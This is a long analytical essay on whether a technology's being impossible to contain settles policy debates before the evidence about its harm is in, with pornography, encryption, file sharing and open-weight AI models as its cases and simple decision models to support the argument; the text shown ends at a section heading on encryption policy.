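# When a technology cannot be contained: policy debates settled before the evidence

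## What it means to say a technology cannot be contained

Some policy debates about a technology end because it has spread too far to restrict, even though people still disagree about whether it does harm. Pornography is an example. In *Pornography, Obscenity, and the Limits of Regulation* (2026), the programmer and teacher Greg Wilson describes the same cycle in photography, cinema, videotape and the internet. Governments first made pornography in the new medium a crime, then enforced the law selectively and often corruptly. Eventually the law came to accommodate it. No one ever settled who suffers from the production of pornography, who suffers from its consumption, or whether law can help with either.

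Wilson's short essay does not explain why the cycle ends where it does. Courts may have relented because the material was everywhere, or because judges and voters had come to object to it less. If the second explanation is right, the spread of cameras and video recorders did not decide the outcome. Telling the two explanations apart requires a clearer idea of what it means for a technology to be beyond control.

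The same idea appears in arguments about very different technologies. One is encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. In end-to-end encryption, the keys are stored on the users' devices, so the company carrying the message cannot read it either. Governments have argued for decades over whether the public should have strong encryption and whether the police should have guaranteed access.

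Peer-to-peer file sharing lets people copy music and films directly from one another's computers, so there is no central store for a court to shut down. Record companies blamed it for falling sales, and economists have disagreed about how much of the fall it caused. Anyone with a browser, including children, can view online pornography unless a website or filter blocks them, and much of the current argument is about whether such barriers work.

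The newest case is the open-weight AI model. A language model is in practice a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer sets by training the model on data. The developer of an open-weight model publishes that file, so anyone can download, run and modify it. The developer of a closed model keeps the file private and offers the model only through its own service, where the developer can turn customers away.

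### Of what, from whom, for how long, at what cost

People use the word "contain" loosely. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and the writer Michael Bhaskar define containment as the ability to "monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies", which covers everything from keeping statistics to abolition. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), they also propose something close to a law of history, that almost every foundational technology gets cheaper and easier to use and then spreads widely. Their examples include planes. Yet in an interview for Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), Suleyman named aircraft as a containment success, thanks to extremely strict licensing.

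Planes spread across the world but unlicensed airlines did not, so it can be true both that aviation was contained and that it wasn't, depending on whether we mean the technology or a particular use of it. Containment means keeping a specified technology, or a specified use of it, away from a stated group for a stated time without an unacceptable burden. A technology is uncontainable when no available policy can achieve this.

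The thing to be contained can be an object, a piece of knowledge or a single use. A government that cannot suppress the mathematics of encryption may still be able to tell a large messaging company how to build its app. It matters just as much whom the policy is meant to stop. Keeping most twelve-year-olds off a website is a more modest aim than keeping every determined adult off it, and a policy can achieve the first while failing completely at the second.

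When people say a technology cannot be contained, they most often leave out the time frame. "It will get out eventually" is an objection to a permanent ban, but a rather weak objection to a two-year delay if somebody uses the two years. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls such an interval an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*.

Containing a technology takes money and monitoring, and it also blocks some legitimate uses. Online age checks generally take some privacy from adults. Wilson adds that age checks and filters would make it harder for isolated gay and transgender teenagers to find information about themselves. Suleyman and Bhaskar fear that some states will respond to dangerous technologies with constant surveillance of everyone.

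How much burden a society should accept to contain a technology is a political judgement, so the claim that a technology "cannot be contained" is rarely purely technical. Often the speaker means that containment is possible but would require sacrifices nobody ought to make. That may well be right, but it is a claim about values, and people who consider the technology's harms more serious will reasonably reject it.

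### What decides whether containment is possible

The cost of copying determines how much a single leak matters. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, explained in *Youth, Pornography, and the Internet* (2002) that people can copy a digital file any number of times, often with no loss of quality, and send it to a large audience for almost nothing. They also noted that there is no book or photograph for an officer to seize on the way. One stray copy of a film is therefore nearly as good as a million, which is not true of a centrifuge.

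A technology is easier to contain when it depends on scarce physical inputs, because a government can count them. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, however much the public knows about bomb design, whereas encryption needs only an ordinary computer. AI is harder to classify because training a leading model takes a building full of specialised chips, but a small finished model can run on a good gaming computer.

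How visible a technology is depends partly on its physical size. An enrichment plant needs unusual parts and a lot of power, while someone reading an encrypted message looks like someone reading any other message. The internet makes detection even harder for enforcers because, as the National Academies pointed out, it carries traffic without requiring senders to identify themselves.

Whether a technology can be contained also depends on how many suppliers there are and how many governments have authority over them. A regulator can inspect ten factories in one country but can do little about a hundred thousand websites abroad, particularly when other governments disagree with it about what is harmful, as they do about obscenity. By 2002, publishing to the whole world cost only a few hundred dollars.

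Strong demand makes a technology harder to contain because it gives people a reason to evade controls, as it did when millions wanted free music. Weak demand makes containment easier, though less than one might expect when a few users could do most of the damage.

The last factor is whether any chokepoints remain. These are suppliers, inputs or services that most users depend on and that a government can regulate. They can matter even when every other factor favours spread. Around 2002, many internet service providers declined to carry certain newsgroups (public discussion boards), including some that held a large volume of child pornography. The files were still easy to copy, and a few websites offered a way round the block. But according to the National Academies, the groups ceased to exist for most practical purposes for those providers' subscribers.

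Adding these properties up into a score would be a mistake, because one scarce input can hold back a technology that is otherwise easy to spread, as is roughly the case with nuclear weapons. The properties also change over time. Governments that could contain a technology when it needed a warehouse may no longer be able to once it fits on a laptop.

### Counting what leaks

No restriction stops everything, so the useful question is how much continues and where it goes. Suppose a government forbids some activity to some group. What the group did before the restriction then divides into four parts:

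A = N + C + M + S

Here A is the activity before the restriction. N is use that was already at suppliers who ignore the rule, and stays there. C is use that continues through circumvention, for example through a virtual private network, a service that makes a user appear to be in another country. M is use that moves to other suppliers, and S is use that stops. Leakage is the share of the activity that continues:

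leakage = (N + C + M) / A = 1 − S / A

A hypothetical example shows why this accounting matters. Suppose the group spent 100 hours on the activity before the restriction. Afterwards, 20 of those hours continue at suppliers who ignore the rule, 15 continue through circumvention, 25 move elsewhere and 40 stop, so leakage is 60%. The suppliers who obey the rule provided 80 of the original hours and now record none from inside the country. A minister could truthfully announce a 100% fall at every law-abiding supplier, even though half of those 80 hours continued through circumvention or moved elsewhere.

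An opponent can mislead just as easily by pointing to a jump in sales of virtual private networks and calling the policy a failure. That jump is C, and it gives no information about S.

Leakage is a measure of activity, but the purpose of a restriction is usually to prevent harm. The efficacy of a restriction, written e, is the share of harm it prevents, which can be well above or well below the share of activity that stops. Suppose that ten of 100 users cause nine units of harm each and the other ninety cause one unit each, for a total of 180. If forty low-harm users give up, e = 40/180, or about 22%. If the forty who give up include all ten high-harm users, the restriction prevents 90 + 30 = 120 units and e is about 67%. Leakage is 60% in both cases. Efficacy can even be negative, if the restriction drives people from a supplier with some rules to a supplier with none.

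The account also uses past activity as its baseline. If use was growing quickly anyway, a restriction can prevent a good deal of use while the total still rises, so an accurate estimate requires comparing actual use with what would have happened without the restriction.

How much leakage is tolerable depends on what leaks. A record company could tolerate 60% leakage if enough of the remaining 40% returned as paying customers. Nobody could be comfortable with that rate for a practical method of making smallpox, and perhaps not even with 1%.

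### Fixed capabilities and moving frontiers

The discussion so far has assumed a technology that does not change, but AI keeps advancing. Toner accounts for this by distinguishing two kinds of policy target. A fixed-capability target is meant to keep one level of ability out of reach, however cheap that ability becomes. One example is stopping AI from helping a novice attack the power grid. A frontier target covers only the most advanced systems at any given time, whatever they can do.

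Toner argues that export controls on advanced chips are useless for preventing someone from stacking eight of them in a basement, but much more realistic as a way to reduce the number of organisations that can build a computing cluster with hundreds of thousands.

Toner explains the difficulty of a fixed-capability target with a thought experiment in which the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon keeps falling. At first, inspectors would watch mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Enforcement would become more invasive and less effective every year. Toner thinks AI is developing this way, although nuclear technology did not, and that it often takes only a couple of years before something that needed a world-class cluster runs on a high-end gaming chip. According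 to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip are a year or less behind the best models of any kind.

There is a simple model behind this. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write the performance p of a trained model as a function of the money i that a developer invests in computing:

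p = f(i)

Better chips and better algorithms raise the whole curve f over time. Reaching a given performance p then takes less investment i, so more people can do it (the "access effect"). The biggest spenders also move ahead, because a higher p is possible with the same i (the "performance effect"). New dangers appear first at a few large developers and then spread. A frontier target can therefore remain feasible for years while every fixed-capability target behind it becomes infeasible.

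Some people conclude that only frontier models matter, because defenders with the best models can protect everyone against attackers with older ones. Toner accepts that this may partly work in some cases. Pilz and colleagues think it plausible for computer security, where defenders could use a stronger model to find software flaws before attackers with weaker models exploit them. They are less hopeful about biotechnology, where defence may be much harder than attack even with the better model.

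Roodman and Bye (2026) measured how fast a fixed AI capability gets cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, they calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) in mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that this cost falls about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

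Suppose, then, that a task costs $100,000 to run when a model first manages it. After t years the cost is $100,000 / 13^t. It reaches $100 when 13^t = 1,000, which gives

t = ln 1,000 / ln 13 ≈ 2.7 years.

A sum that a company or a government might spend on one attempt has become a sum that a student might spend.

The 13-fold figure is an average. Costs fall fastest when a capability is new, at 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later, so anyone hoping to use the early years has less time than the average rate would give them. If the rate slows smoothly, the cost drops roughly 300-fold in the first two years. The decline can also come in jumps. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that costs on one hard mathematics benchmark barely moved between 2025 and 2026, then fell sharply in the middle of 2026. A government would have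 trouble using the average to predict when a particular capability will become affordable.

Other estimates are both higher and lower than 13-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Epoch AI's *how persistent is the inference cost burden* uses 5- to 10-fold and warns that part of the fall may come from the use of benchmarks, on which small models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well.

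The figures that fit the worked example least well come from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which builds a price index from 3,208 models and 86 providers. Quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. But the price buyers paid per completed task stopped falling, because newer "reasoning" models generate much more text before they answer.

| Estimate | Fall in cost per year | Time for $100,000 to become $100 |
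|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, cheapest route to a fixed score | 13-fold | 2.7 years |
| Epoch AI, earlier range | 5- to 10-fold | 3.0 to 4.3 years |
| Zhu, quality-adjusted price index | 2.1-fold | 9.5 years |
| Zhu, per completed task | none | never, on this trend |

For a fixed-capability target, Roodman and Bye's measure is the most relevant because it tracks the cheapest way to reach an unchanging standard, which is the way somebody seeking a forbidden ability will take. But Zhu's figures show that it leaves out the difference between an exam question, which is short and has a right answer, and a real attack, which is long and full of failed attempts. The cost of a whole attack may therefore fall more slowly than the cost of its parts. The 2.7-year figure is best read as an illustration of how quickly a price barrier can disappear.

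The $100 also pays only for running a model that somebody else has already trained. Training costs fall too, though apparently more slowly. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of a little under 4-fold a year. At that pace, a training bill of $100 million would still be almost $3 million after 2.7 years.

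A group that could never train a dangerous model may therefore be able to afford to run one, if it can get a copy. The developer of a closed model can refuse to serve the group or build the model to decline the task, but the file for an open-weight model is already on the user's machine.

### Irreversibility, slow law and the Collingridge dilemma

Uncontainability and irreversibility are different, though people often confuse them. Publishing a model's parameters is irreversible, as Pilz and colleagues stress, because the developer gives up all control over the copies. But an irreversible step need not make a technology uncontainable. Nobody can unpublish the physics of the atomic bomb, yet governments have kept bombs out of most hands by controlling the material needed to build them. A technology can also be uncontainable while its use is reversible. No government managed to get rid of pornographic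 videotapes, but hardly anyone watches them now.

Slow lawmaking is also a different problem from uncontainability. The sharing of intimate images without consent spread with smartphones and social media, but the United Kingdom passed a specific law against it only in 2015. Until then the obstacle was the lack of a statute, which Parliament could fix. When a technology is uncontainable, even a well-drafted law that is in force may change very little. Legislators who confuse the two problems may give up on something they have never tried to regulate, or pass another law after several have failed.

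The closest related idea is a dilemma that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980 in *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, society could control it but does not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that early ignorance is hard to avoid because a young technology is still changing, and its effects show only once people have deployed it widely and built their lives and businesses around it.

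Collingridge's dilemma makes control costly and slow, but not impossible. Collingridge thought societies could do something about it, and recommended making decisions that are easy to correct, keeping several technical options open at once, and taking care not to let any one technology become entrenched. Some of this advice conflicts with what containment requires. Collingridge argued that a society can change course more easily with many small production units than with a few huge ones, such as large power stations, that have specialised, expensive infrastructure. But a few huge units are ideal for a government that wants to keep a technology away from somebody, because it knows where they are. File-sharing software is easier to abandon than a large power station but harder to contain.

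*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) also distinguishes the dilemma's assumptions about time, knowledge and power. The assumption about knowledge is the doubtful one here. Collingridge assumes that a technology's consequences become apparent, but too late. In Wilson's cycle, they never become entirely clear. By the time pornography in each new medium had gained legal acceptance, control had become difficult and people were still arguing about who, if anyone, it had hurt.

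## The argument that uncontainability settles the debate, premise by premise

People who consider a debate over because the technology is already everywhere rarely spell out their reasoning. In full, it has four premises:

1. The technology will spread whatever legislators do.
2. A restriction that cannot stop the spread prevents little harm.
3. Restriction has real costs.
4. Evidence about harm matters only to the choice between permitting the technology and restricting it.

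If all four premises hold, a government should permit the technology, and it can decide this without finding out whether the technology is harmful. This is a stronger claim than the familiar one that governments sometimes have to act before the evidence is in, because it implies that a government would have no reason to consider even complete and undisputed evidence.

In the debate over AI, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, accept something close to the first three premises. They argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. They think nonproliferation, the strategy of preventing access to a dangerous capability, can delay access by a few months at most, and that governments would have to impose increasingly heavy restrictions to achieve even that. They want governments to invest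 in resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, and don't conclude that nobody needs to study the harm. They therefore accept most of the argument but reject its last premise.

### When evidence about harm can change the choice

A small model makes the argument exact. Let p be the probability that the technology is harmful, and H the harm it will do if it is harmful and nobody restricts it. A restriction prevents a share e of that harm (its efficacy) and costs C. Here C covers every burden the restriction imposes, and no longer stands for circumvented use, as it did in the accounting of leakage. Restriction pays when

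e × H × p > C

which is the same as saying that p must exceed C / (e × H). Since no probability is greater than 1, evidence about p can change the choice only if

e × H > C.

If e × H is smaller than C, the restriction is not worth imposing, even when everyone is certain that the technology is harmful. The premises that restrictions leak and that they have real costs must together establish that inequality.

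Suppose that C = 20 and p = 0.5, and count permitting the technology as zero. If H = 100 and the restriction works perfectly, so that e = 1, then restricting without further evidence is worth

1 × 100 × 0.5 − 20 = 30

and the government restricts. Now suppose it could learn the truth first. Half the time the technology turns out to be harmful, and restricting it is worth 100 − 20 = 80. The other half of the time it is harmless and the government leaves it alone, which is worth 0. The average is 40, so perfect evidence is worth 40 − 30 = 10. That 10 is the cost of 20 which the government avoids in the half of cases where restriction would have been a mistake.

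If the same restriction prevents only a tenth of the harm, e = 0.1, and restricting without evidence is worth

0.1 × 100 × 0.5 − 20 = −15

so the government permits the technology. If it then learned for certain that the technology was harmful, restriction would still be worth 10 − 20 = −10, and it would go on permitting. The evidence is worth nothing.

But if H rises to 1,000, the same feeble restriction prevents 100 units of harm when the technology is harmful, as many as the perfect restriction did when H was 100. Restricting without evidence is worth 0.1 × 1,000 × 0.5 − 20 = 30, and choosing with perfect evidence is worth 0.5 × (100 − 20) = 40, so the evidence is again worth 10.

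| Harm H | Efficacy e | e × H | p above which restriction pays | Choice without evidence | Value of perfect evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.2 | restrict | 10 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | none | permit | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.2 | restrict | 10 |

A restriction that lets through nine tenths of the harm can still be worth debating if the technology might be catastrophic. Anyone who wants to end the debate by arguing that a restriction will leak also has to show that the harm at stake is too small to justify a leaky one.

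The value of evidence also does not fall in proportion to efficacy. With H at 100, it stays at 10 as e falls from 1 to 0.4, because in that range the government would restrict if it knew nothing more, and evidence would spare it the same mistake. Below 0.4 the value falls, reaching zero at 0.2.

Doctors face the same problem when they decide whether to treat a patient who may be ill. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) showed that a doctor should withhold treatment if the disease is improbable enough, treat without testing if it is probable enough, and order a test only if the probability is in between. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (Felder and Mayrhofer, 2017) added the possibility that the treatment fails, which corresponds roughly to e here.

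The medical version has two thresholds because tests have costs, as does research on technology. Suppose a perfectly reliable study costs 4, with C = 20 and e × H = 100. When p is low, the study is worth p × 80, which exceeds 4 only if p is above 0.05. When p is high, it is worth (1 − p) × 20, which exceeds 4 only if p is below 0.8. Outside the range from 0.05 to 0.8, the government should decide without the study, even though the restriction could work.

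### What the model leaves out

The omission that most weakens the case for deciding without evidence is that H is uncertain too. Nobody can know that e × H is below C without some idea of how bad the harm could get, and that is usually part of what people are arguing about. In the earlier case where evidence was worthless, H was 100 and e was 0.1. If the technology, when harmful, had a one-in-ten chance of doing 1,000 units of harm instead of 100, a government that had to choose now should still permit it. But perfect evidence would be worth 0.5 × 0.1 × 80 = 4, because it might reveal the catastrophic version in time. The argument therefore needs at least enough evidence about harm to put an upper limit on it.

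The model also treats C as fixed, though it varies with e. The law professor Orin Kerr discusses this in *Enforcing Law Online* (2007), a review of a book about how governments control the internet. Moderate enforcement may take only a few lawsuits. The most complete compliance comes from rebuilding the network to a government's design, as China has done, at what Kerr considers an extreme social and economic cost.

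A government can therefore usually choose among several restrictions. Suppose that H = 100 and that the government can choose between the restriction with e = 0.1 and C = 20 and a milder one with e = 0.05 and C = 2. The milder one prevents half as much harm at a tenth of the cost, and it is worth adopting whenever p is above 0.4. Evidence about harm matters to the decision on the milder restriction, even though it is irrelevant to the decision on the stricter one. To dismiss the evidence, an opponent of restriction has to show that e × H is below C for every available restriction, not just for the worst-designed one.

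Efficacy is usually a guess. If people disagree mostly about e, a trial of the restriction may be more useful than another study of the harm. A single number for harm also leaves out who suffers it. A restriction may protect children but reduce adults' privacy, and some people will say that no amount of prevented harm could justify that loss.

### Whether the technology will spread anyway

Many early writers on the internet accepted the premise that law cannot stop the spread. As Goldsmith and Sykes (2001) explain in *The Internet and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, these writers reasoned that anyone can send content cheaply into every country. A government can't stop the content at the border, because information can be rerouted, and it has no power over a source abroad. If a government does gain power over a provider, the provider can cheaply move.

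Authorities could often reach providers, even though each step of the argument is plausible. In 2000 a French court ordered Yahoo to keep visitors in France away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia, which French law prohibits. Yahoo replied that it could not block French users without taking the auctions offline for everyone. But it had assets in France that the authorities could seize, and it took the auctions down. Moving somewhere lawless was also harder than it sounded. Sealand, an abandoned concrete tower in the North Sea, was promoted in 1999 as a haven for companies escaping regulation, and it failed partly because nobody would cooperate with companies based there.

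Kerr takes both stories from the book under review, *Who Controls the Internet?* by Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu, but warns that Goldsmith and Wu picked examples that suited them. Kerr could fill another book of the same title with failures. Online gambling was illegal in every American state, yet about 2,000 gambling sites were taking some $6 billion from Americans. Internet-connected computers came under constant attack, while federal prosecutors charged about a hundred people a year with hacking. Kerr explains the mixed record by arguing that businesses are easier to regulate than individuals, and the general public easier than a few people determined to break the law. Results also change as each side finds new technical tricks, so people can judge a restriction's success only in the near term.

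So "it will spread whatever we do" is a forecast about a particular technology, and such forecasts have sometimes been wrong, including for nuclear weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan at least give specific reasons for theirs about AI: the main techniques are public, rival states can match the leading systems within months, and open-weight models are months behind closed ones. Anyone making the same forecast about another technology should give similarly specific reasons.

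People also misjudge what is feasible in predictable ways, several of which Southwood describes in *The feasibility issue*, a survey of the philosophical literature. We call something infeasible when we only mean that it is unlikely to happen, or that it would be wrong. We also replace the proposal with a more demanding one without saying so, as when somebody dismisses a carbon-neutral economy because one without higher petrol prices is out of the question. "You can't keep children off these sites" may likewise be short for "you can't keep children off these sites without inconveniencing any adult", which is true but a much weaker claim.

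Some of these errors benefit the people who make them. The law professor Derek Bambauer (2012) argues that talk of perfect control often disguises the speaker's policy preferences. A censor looks more powerful if people believe that nothing gets past the filter, and programmers who write tools for evading censorship can raise money more easily if they claim that their tools defeat it.

### Whether a leaky restriction prevents little harm

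Bambauer also makes the most direct case against the premise that a leaky restriction is useless. Critics of internet censorship often argue that it cannot work because anybody can get round it. Bambauer thinks they make three mistakes. They forget that using circumvention tools is risky, since it draws the attention of a government that can punish people offline. They assume that ordinary users have the skill and patience to install special software and keep it up to date. And they assume that censors want to stop everyone, when a government that wants to keep something from most people needs only to control ordinary browsing. Even in authoritarian countries, few people used the tools.

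Kerr is less sure about the same example. Kerr argues that copyright needs only modest compliance, because owners have a reason to create as long as they can sell enough copies, whereas China's censorship needs much more and would fail if millions of people could ignore it. The two disagree more about what the censorship is for than about how easily people can evade it. A few million evaders are tolerable if the purpose is to shape what the average citizen reads, but they might be enough to defeat the system if the purpose is to stop people organising against the government.

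So the premise is weakest where harm comes from widespread casual use. If a small amount of trouble deters most people, a restriction prevents most of that harm, even if an expert could easily defeat it. The premise is strongest where harm comes from a few determined people, because they will go to the trouble of getting around a restriction. The restriction's efficacy can then be low even when leakage is also low.

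That is a serious point in favour of the argument, and it applies to many of the worst fears about AI. But when a few people could use a technology to do great damage, H is also very large, so a small e can be enough. Whether it is enough depends on the size of both, and pointing to the evaders doesn't establish either.

Another objection is that a law can do more than prevent conduct. It can also express a society's judgement that the conduct is wrong, which may be worth having even if the police rarely catch anyone. A law against sharing intimate images without consent, for example, lets a victim report it to the police as a crime. Philosophers dispute whether that is a good enough reason to legislate. Southwood mentions the view that we ought to adopt a rule only if enforcing it is feasible, but also argues that a demand nobody can meet may still be a fair basis for criticism. We use such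 a demand to hold people to account, even though it cannot help them decide what to do.

A practical reply to the objection is that an unenforceable law is rarely just a statement. Officials can still use it, and may do so selectively, as they did in Wilson's history of pornography. Evidence is still needed when a law expresses a norm, because condemning harmless conduct achieves nothing. The law's expressive value therefore also depends on p. In the example where e × H was 10 and C was 20, the evidence would matter again if the law had an expressive value of more than 10 that existed only if the technology was harmful.

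### Costs, and what "ought implies can" rules out

Hardly anyone denies that restriction has drawbacks, so the disagreement is about how serious they are. Kapoor and Narayanan think people underestimate them. Controlling nuclear weapons has taken international inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though the technology has a physical bottleneck. They expect that restricting AI would require governments to license model releases, limit open-weight models and perhaps control what researchers publish. They challenge supporters of such restrictions to say where they would stop.

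It's a fair challenge, but a government can judge each restriction separately and refuse the next one. Congress did roughly that in an example from the same essay. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly helped a crime with their instructions. Congress gave up on containing the information, and the resulting law burdened everybody else far less.

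Some people would like to avoid this weighing by appealing to the principle that "ought implies can", usually ascribed to Immanuel Kant. They argue that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do, so if a government cannot contain a technology, it has no duty to contain it, and debating the harm is pointless.

Everything then depends on the meaning of "can". According to Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, a state of affairs is feasible, roughly, if we could actually bring it about. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, divides this into two notions. In the binary sense, an outcome O is feasible if somebody has an available action A that gives it any chance at all:

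P(O | A) > 0

In the scalar sense, an outcome's feasibility is its probability given the best action available to anyone. Only hard constraints, such as logic, the laws of nature or the absolute limit of a budget, make an outcome infeasible in the binary sense. Economic, institutional and cultural obstacles are soft constraints. They make success less likely but do not rule it out, and a government can sometimes weaken them over time.

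"Ought implies can" concerns feasibility in the binary sense, and on this account very few policies fail the test. Cost is a separate matter, as Lawford-Smith shows with a vineyard whose grapes will rot unless somebody flies in pickers from several countries away. Saving the grapes is feasible but probably not worth the cost.

Some philosophers define the feasible as what we can achieve without undue burden, which would bring burdensome restrictions within the principle. Southwood rejects this definition for a reason that bears on containment. We can stop considering an option that is truly infeasible, but not one that is merely very burdensome, since all the alternatives may be even more so.

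A stricter test, which Southwood proposed earlier with Geoffrey Brennan, counts an outcome as feasible only if the agent would be reasonably likely to succeed by trying. Southwood's example of an outcome that fails is the eradication of recreational drugs, which the Australian government has no reasonable prospect of achieving however hard it tries. The example fits the argument well, but it also shows the argument's limits, because a government that cannot eradicate drugs may still be able to reduce the number of deaths from them. Likewise, it may be feasible to delay a technology even if a permanent ban is hopeless.

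Feasibility also depends on who is acting, since one country may be unable to contain a technology that a group of countries could contain together. Lawford-Smith counts the unwillingness of others as a constraint on what an agent can achieve, but not the agent's own unwillingness. A parliament can therefore cite its neighbours' refusal to cooperate as a reason that containment is infeasible, but not its own lack of political will, because it is deciding whether to have that will.

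Lawford-Smith adds that an aim with low feasibility may still be worth pursuing if success would be good enough, but an aim with zero feasibility never is. Similar reasoning can justify a weak restriction on a catastrophic technology. A 10% chance of preventing all the harm has the same expected value as a certainty of preventing 10% of it, even if the two feel quite different.

The principle therefore supports the argument less than it seems to. It would settle the choice without evidence only for restrictions that have no effect at all. For any other restriction, opponents have to argue that the effect doesn't justify the burdens, and for that they need estimates of the harm.

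### What else evidence is for

The argument assumes that evidence of harm is useful only for deciding whether to restrict a technology. This is the easiest premise to reject. Even if restriction is hopeless, courts need the evidence to decide whether a company should compensate someone for an injury, schools and parents need it to decide what to teach, and doctors need it to recognise and treat people who have been hurt. It can also help people decide whether to use the technology.

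In the model, evidence was worth nothing for the restriction that cost 20 and prevented a tenth of 100 units of harm. Now suppose that a programme of education and help for victims costs 10 and prevents or repairs 40% of the harm. Without evidence, the programme is worth 0.4 × 100 × 0.5 − 10 = 10, so the government should fund it. With perfect evidence, the government would fund it only if the technology was harmful, which is worth 0.5 × (40 − 10) = 15 on average. The evidence is now worth 5, even though the restriction has not changed.

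Kapoor and Narayanan give many real examples of such measures. When malicious programs began to spread across the internet, defenders paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and got better at distributing fixes, rather than restricting access to computers. Software that finds vulnerabilities automatically was freely available to attackers too, but it became a core tool of defence, partly because defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing. For biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking dangerous materials.

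A defender of the argument can reply that many of these measures are worth taking regardless, so a government could adopt them without settling how much AI adds to the danger. Kapoor and Narayanan say, for example, that better biosecurity helps whether or not the danger comes from AI. The reply holds for the cheapest and most general defences. But Kapoor and Narayanan also list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended against AI-assisted attacks, and no government will fully fund defences for all of these at once. To choose among them, a government has to know where the harm is likely to occur and how large it will be.

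### Four ways a debate can end

*Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987) notes that "closure" covers both controversies that reach a final resolution and those that end without reaching resolution or truth. Debates about technology end in at least four ways: by evidence, by infeasibility, by a ruling on rights and by commercial accommodation. Only evidence answers the question about harm. Asking what would restart the debate is a good way to tell the four apart.

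A debate settled by evidence should reopen only if better evidence turns up. Debates are probably settled this way less often than one would hope. In 1995 the Clinton administration predicted that without stronger copyright, owners would keep their work off the internet, leaving it empty. Bambauer considers the prediction unfounded, yet copyright owners kept demanding more protection for the next fifteen years. Congress also strengthened copyright repeatedly during those years, so nobody saw what would have happened if it had refused.

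When people stop debating a restriction because they believe it cannot work, a better means of enforcement is enough to revive the debate, even if nobody has learned anything new about the harm. Yahoo told the French court in 2000 that it could not single out visitors from France. By 2007, Kerr reports, commercial services could identify a user's country with up to 99% accuracy, although a determined user could defeat them fairly easily.

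A court can also end a debate by ruling that people are entitled to make or use a technology, even when restricting it would be feasible. In 1984 the US Supreme Court held that selling video recorders did not make the manufacturer liable for customers' copyright infringement, because the machines were widely used for "legitimate, unobjectionable purposes". Video recorders could have been controlled, since companies made them in factories and sold them in shops, where film studios could have enforced a ruling in their favour. Only a later ruling or a change in the law could have reopened the question.

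Video later became a critical source of profit for the film industry, leaving the studios little reason to fight it. Bambauer sees the same pattern in music, where copyright owners had opposed new copying technology since the player piano and then found new revenue in it. Restriction may help bring about this kind of commercial settlement. Kerr summarises an account in which lawsuits against file-sharing services and their users never stopped the copying, but made it risky enough to prepare the way for Apple's iTunes store.

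A commercial accommodation lasts only as long as the business does, and it satisfies only the people who have something to sell. A film studio can accept the video recorder because it can sell cassettes, but someone whose former partner has posted intimate pictures of them online can't be satisfied in this way.

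## Encryption: public access was settled, access for the police was not

From the 1970s until about 2000, the American government tried to limit who could have strong encryption, and then largely gave up. Since then, police forces and several governments have been trying to make technology companies keep a way to read what their customers encrypt, even though anyone who looks for strong encryption can find it for free.

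### Why a cipher is hard to restrict

An encryption system has an algorithm, which is the method of scrambling, and a key. In *The Conflict over Cryptography*, the security researcher Susan Landau explains the difference with the Caesar cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Moving the letters is the algorithm, and the number of places is the key. Cryptographers have held since the late nineteenth century that only the key should be secret. They want the algorithm to be public so that many people can look for flaws in it.

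Encryption is strong if nobody can do much better than trying every possible key. Each extra binary digit, or bit, doubles the number of keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. If a computer could try all of those in one second, trying every 128-bit key would take it 2^88 seconds, or about 10 billion billion years. Using the longer key takes its owner almost no extra computation.

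Public-key cryptography, which researchers at Stanford and MIT developed in the 1970s, lets two people who have never met agree on an encryption key. It relies on calculations that are fast in one direction and very slow in reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is fast, for example, but an ordinary computer takes far longer to recover them from the product. Web browsers use this kind of mathematics when a customer sends a credit card number to an unfamiliar shop.

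An encryption method can be written down, and a working program can be short enough to print on a T-shirt, as some protesters showed in the 1990s. In 1994 the State Department told the engineer Phil Karn that he could freely export a cryptography textbook but not a floppy disk containing source code printed in it, even though anyone abroad could buy the book and type in the code.

### The campaign to limit public encryption

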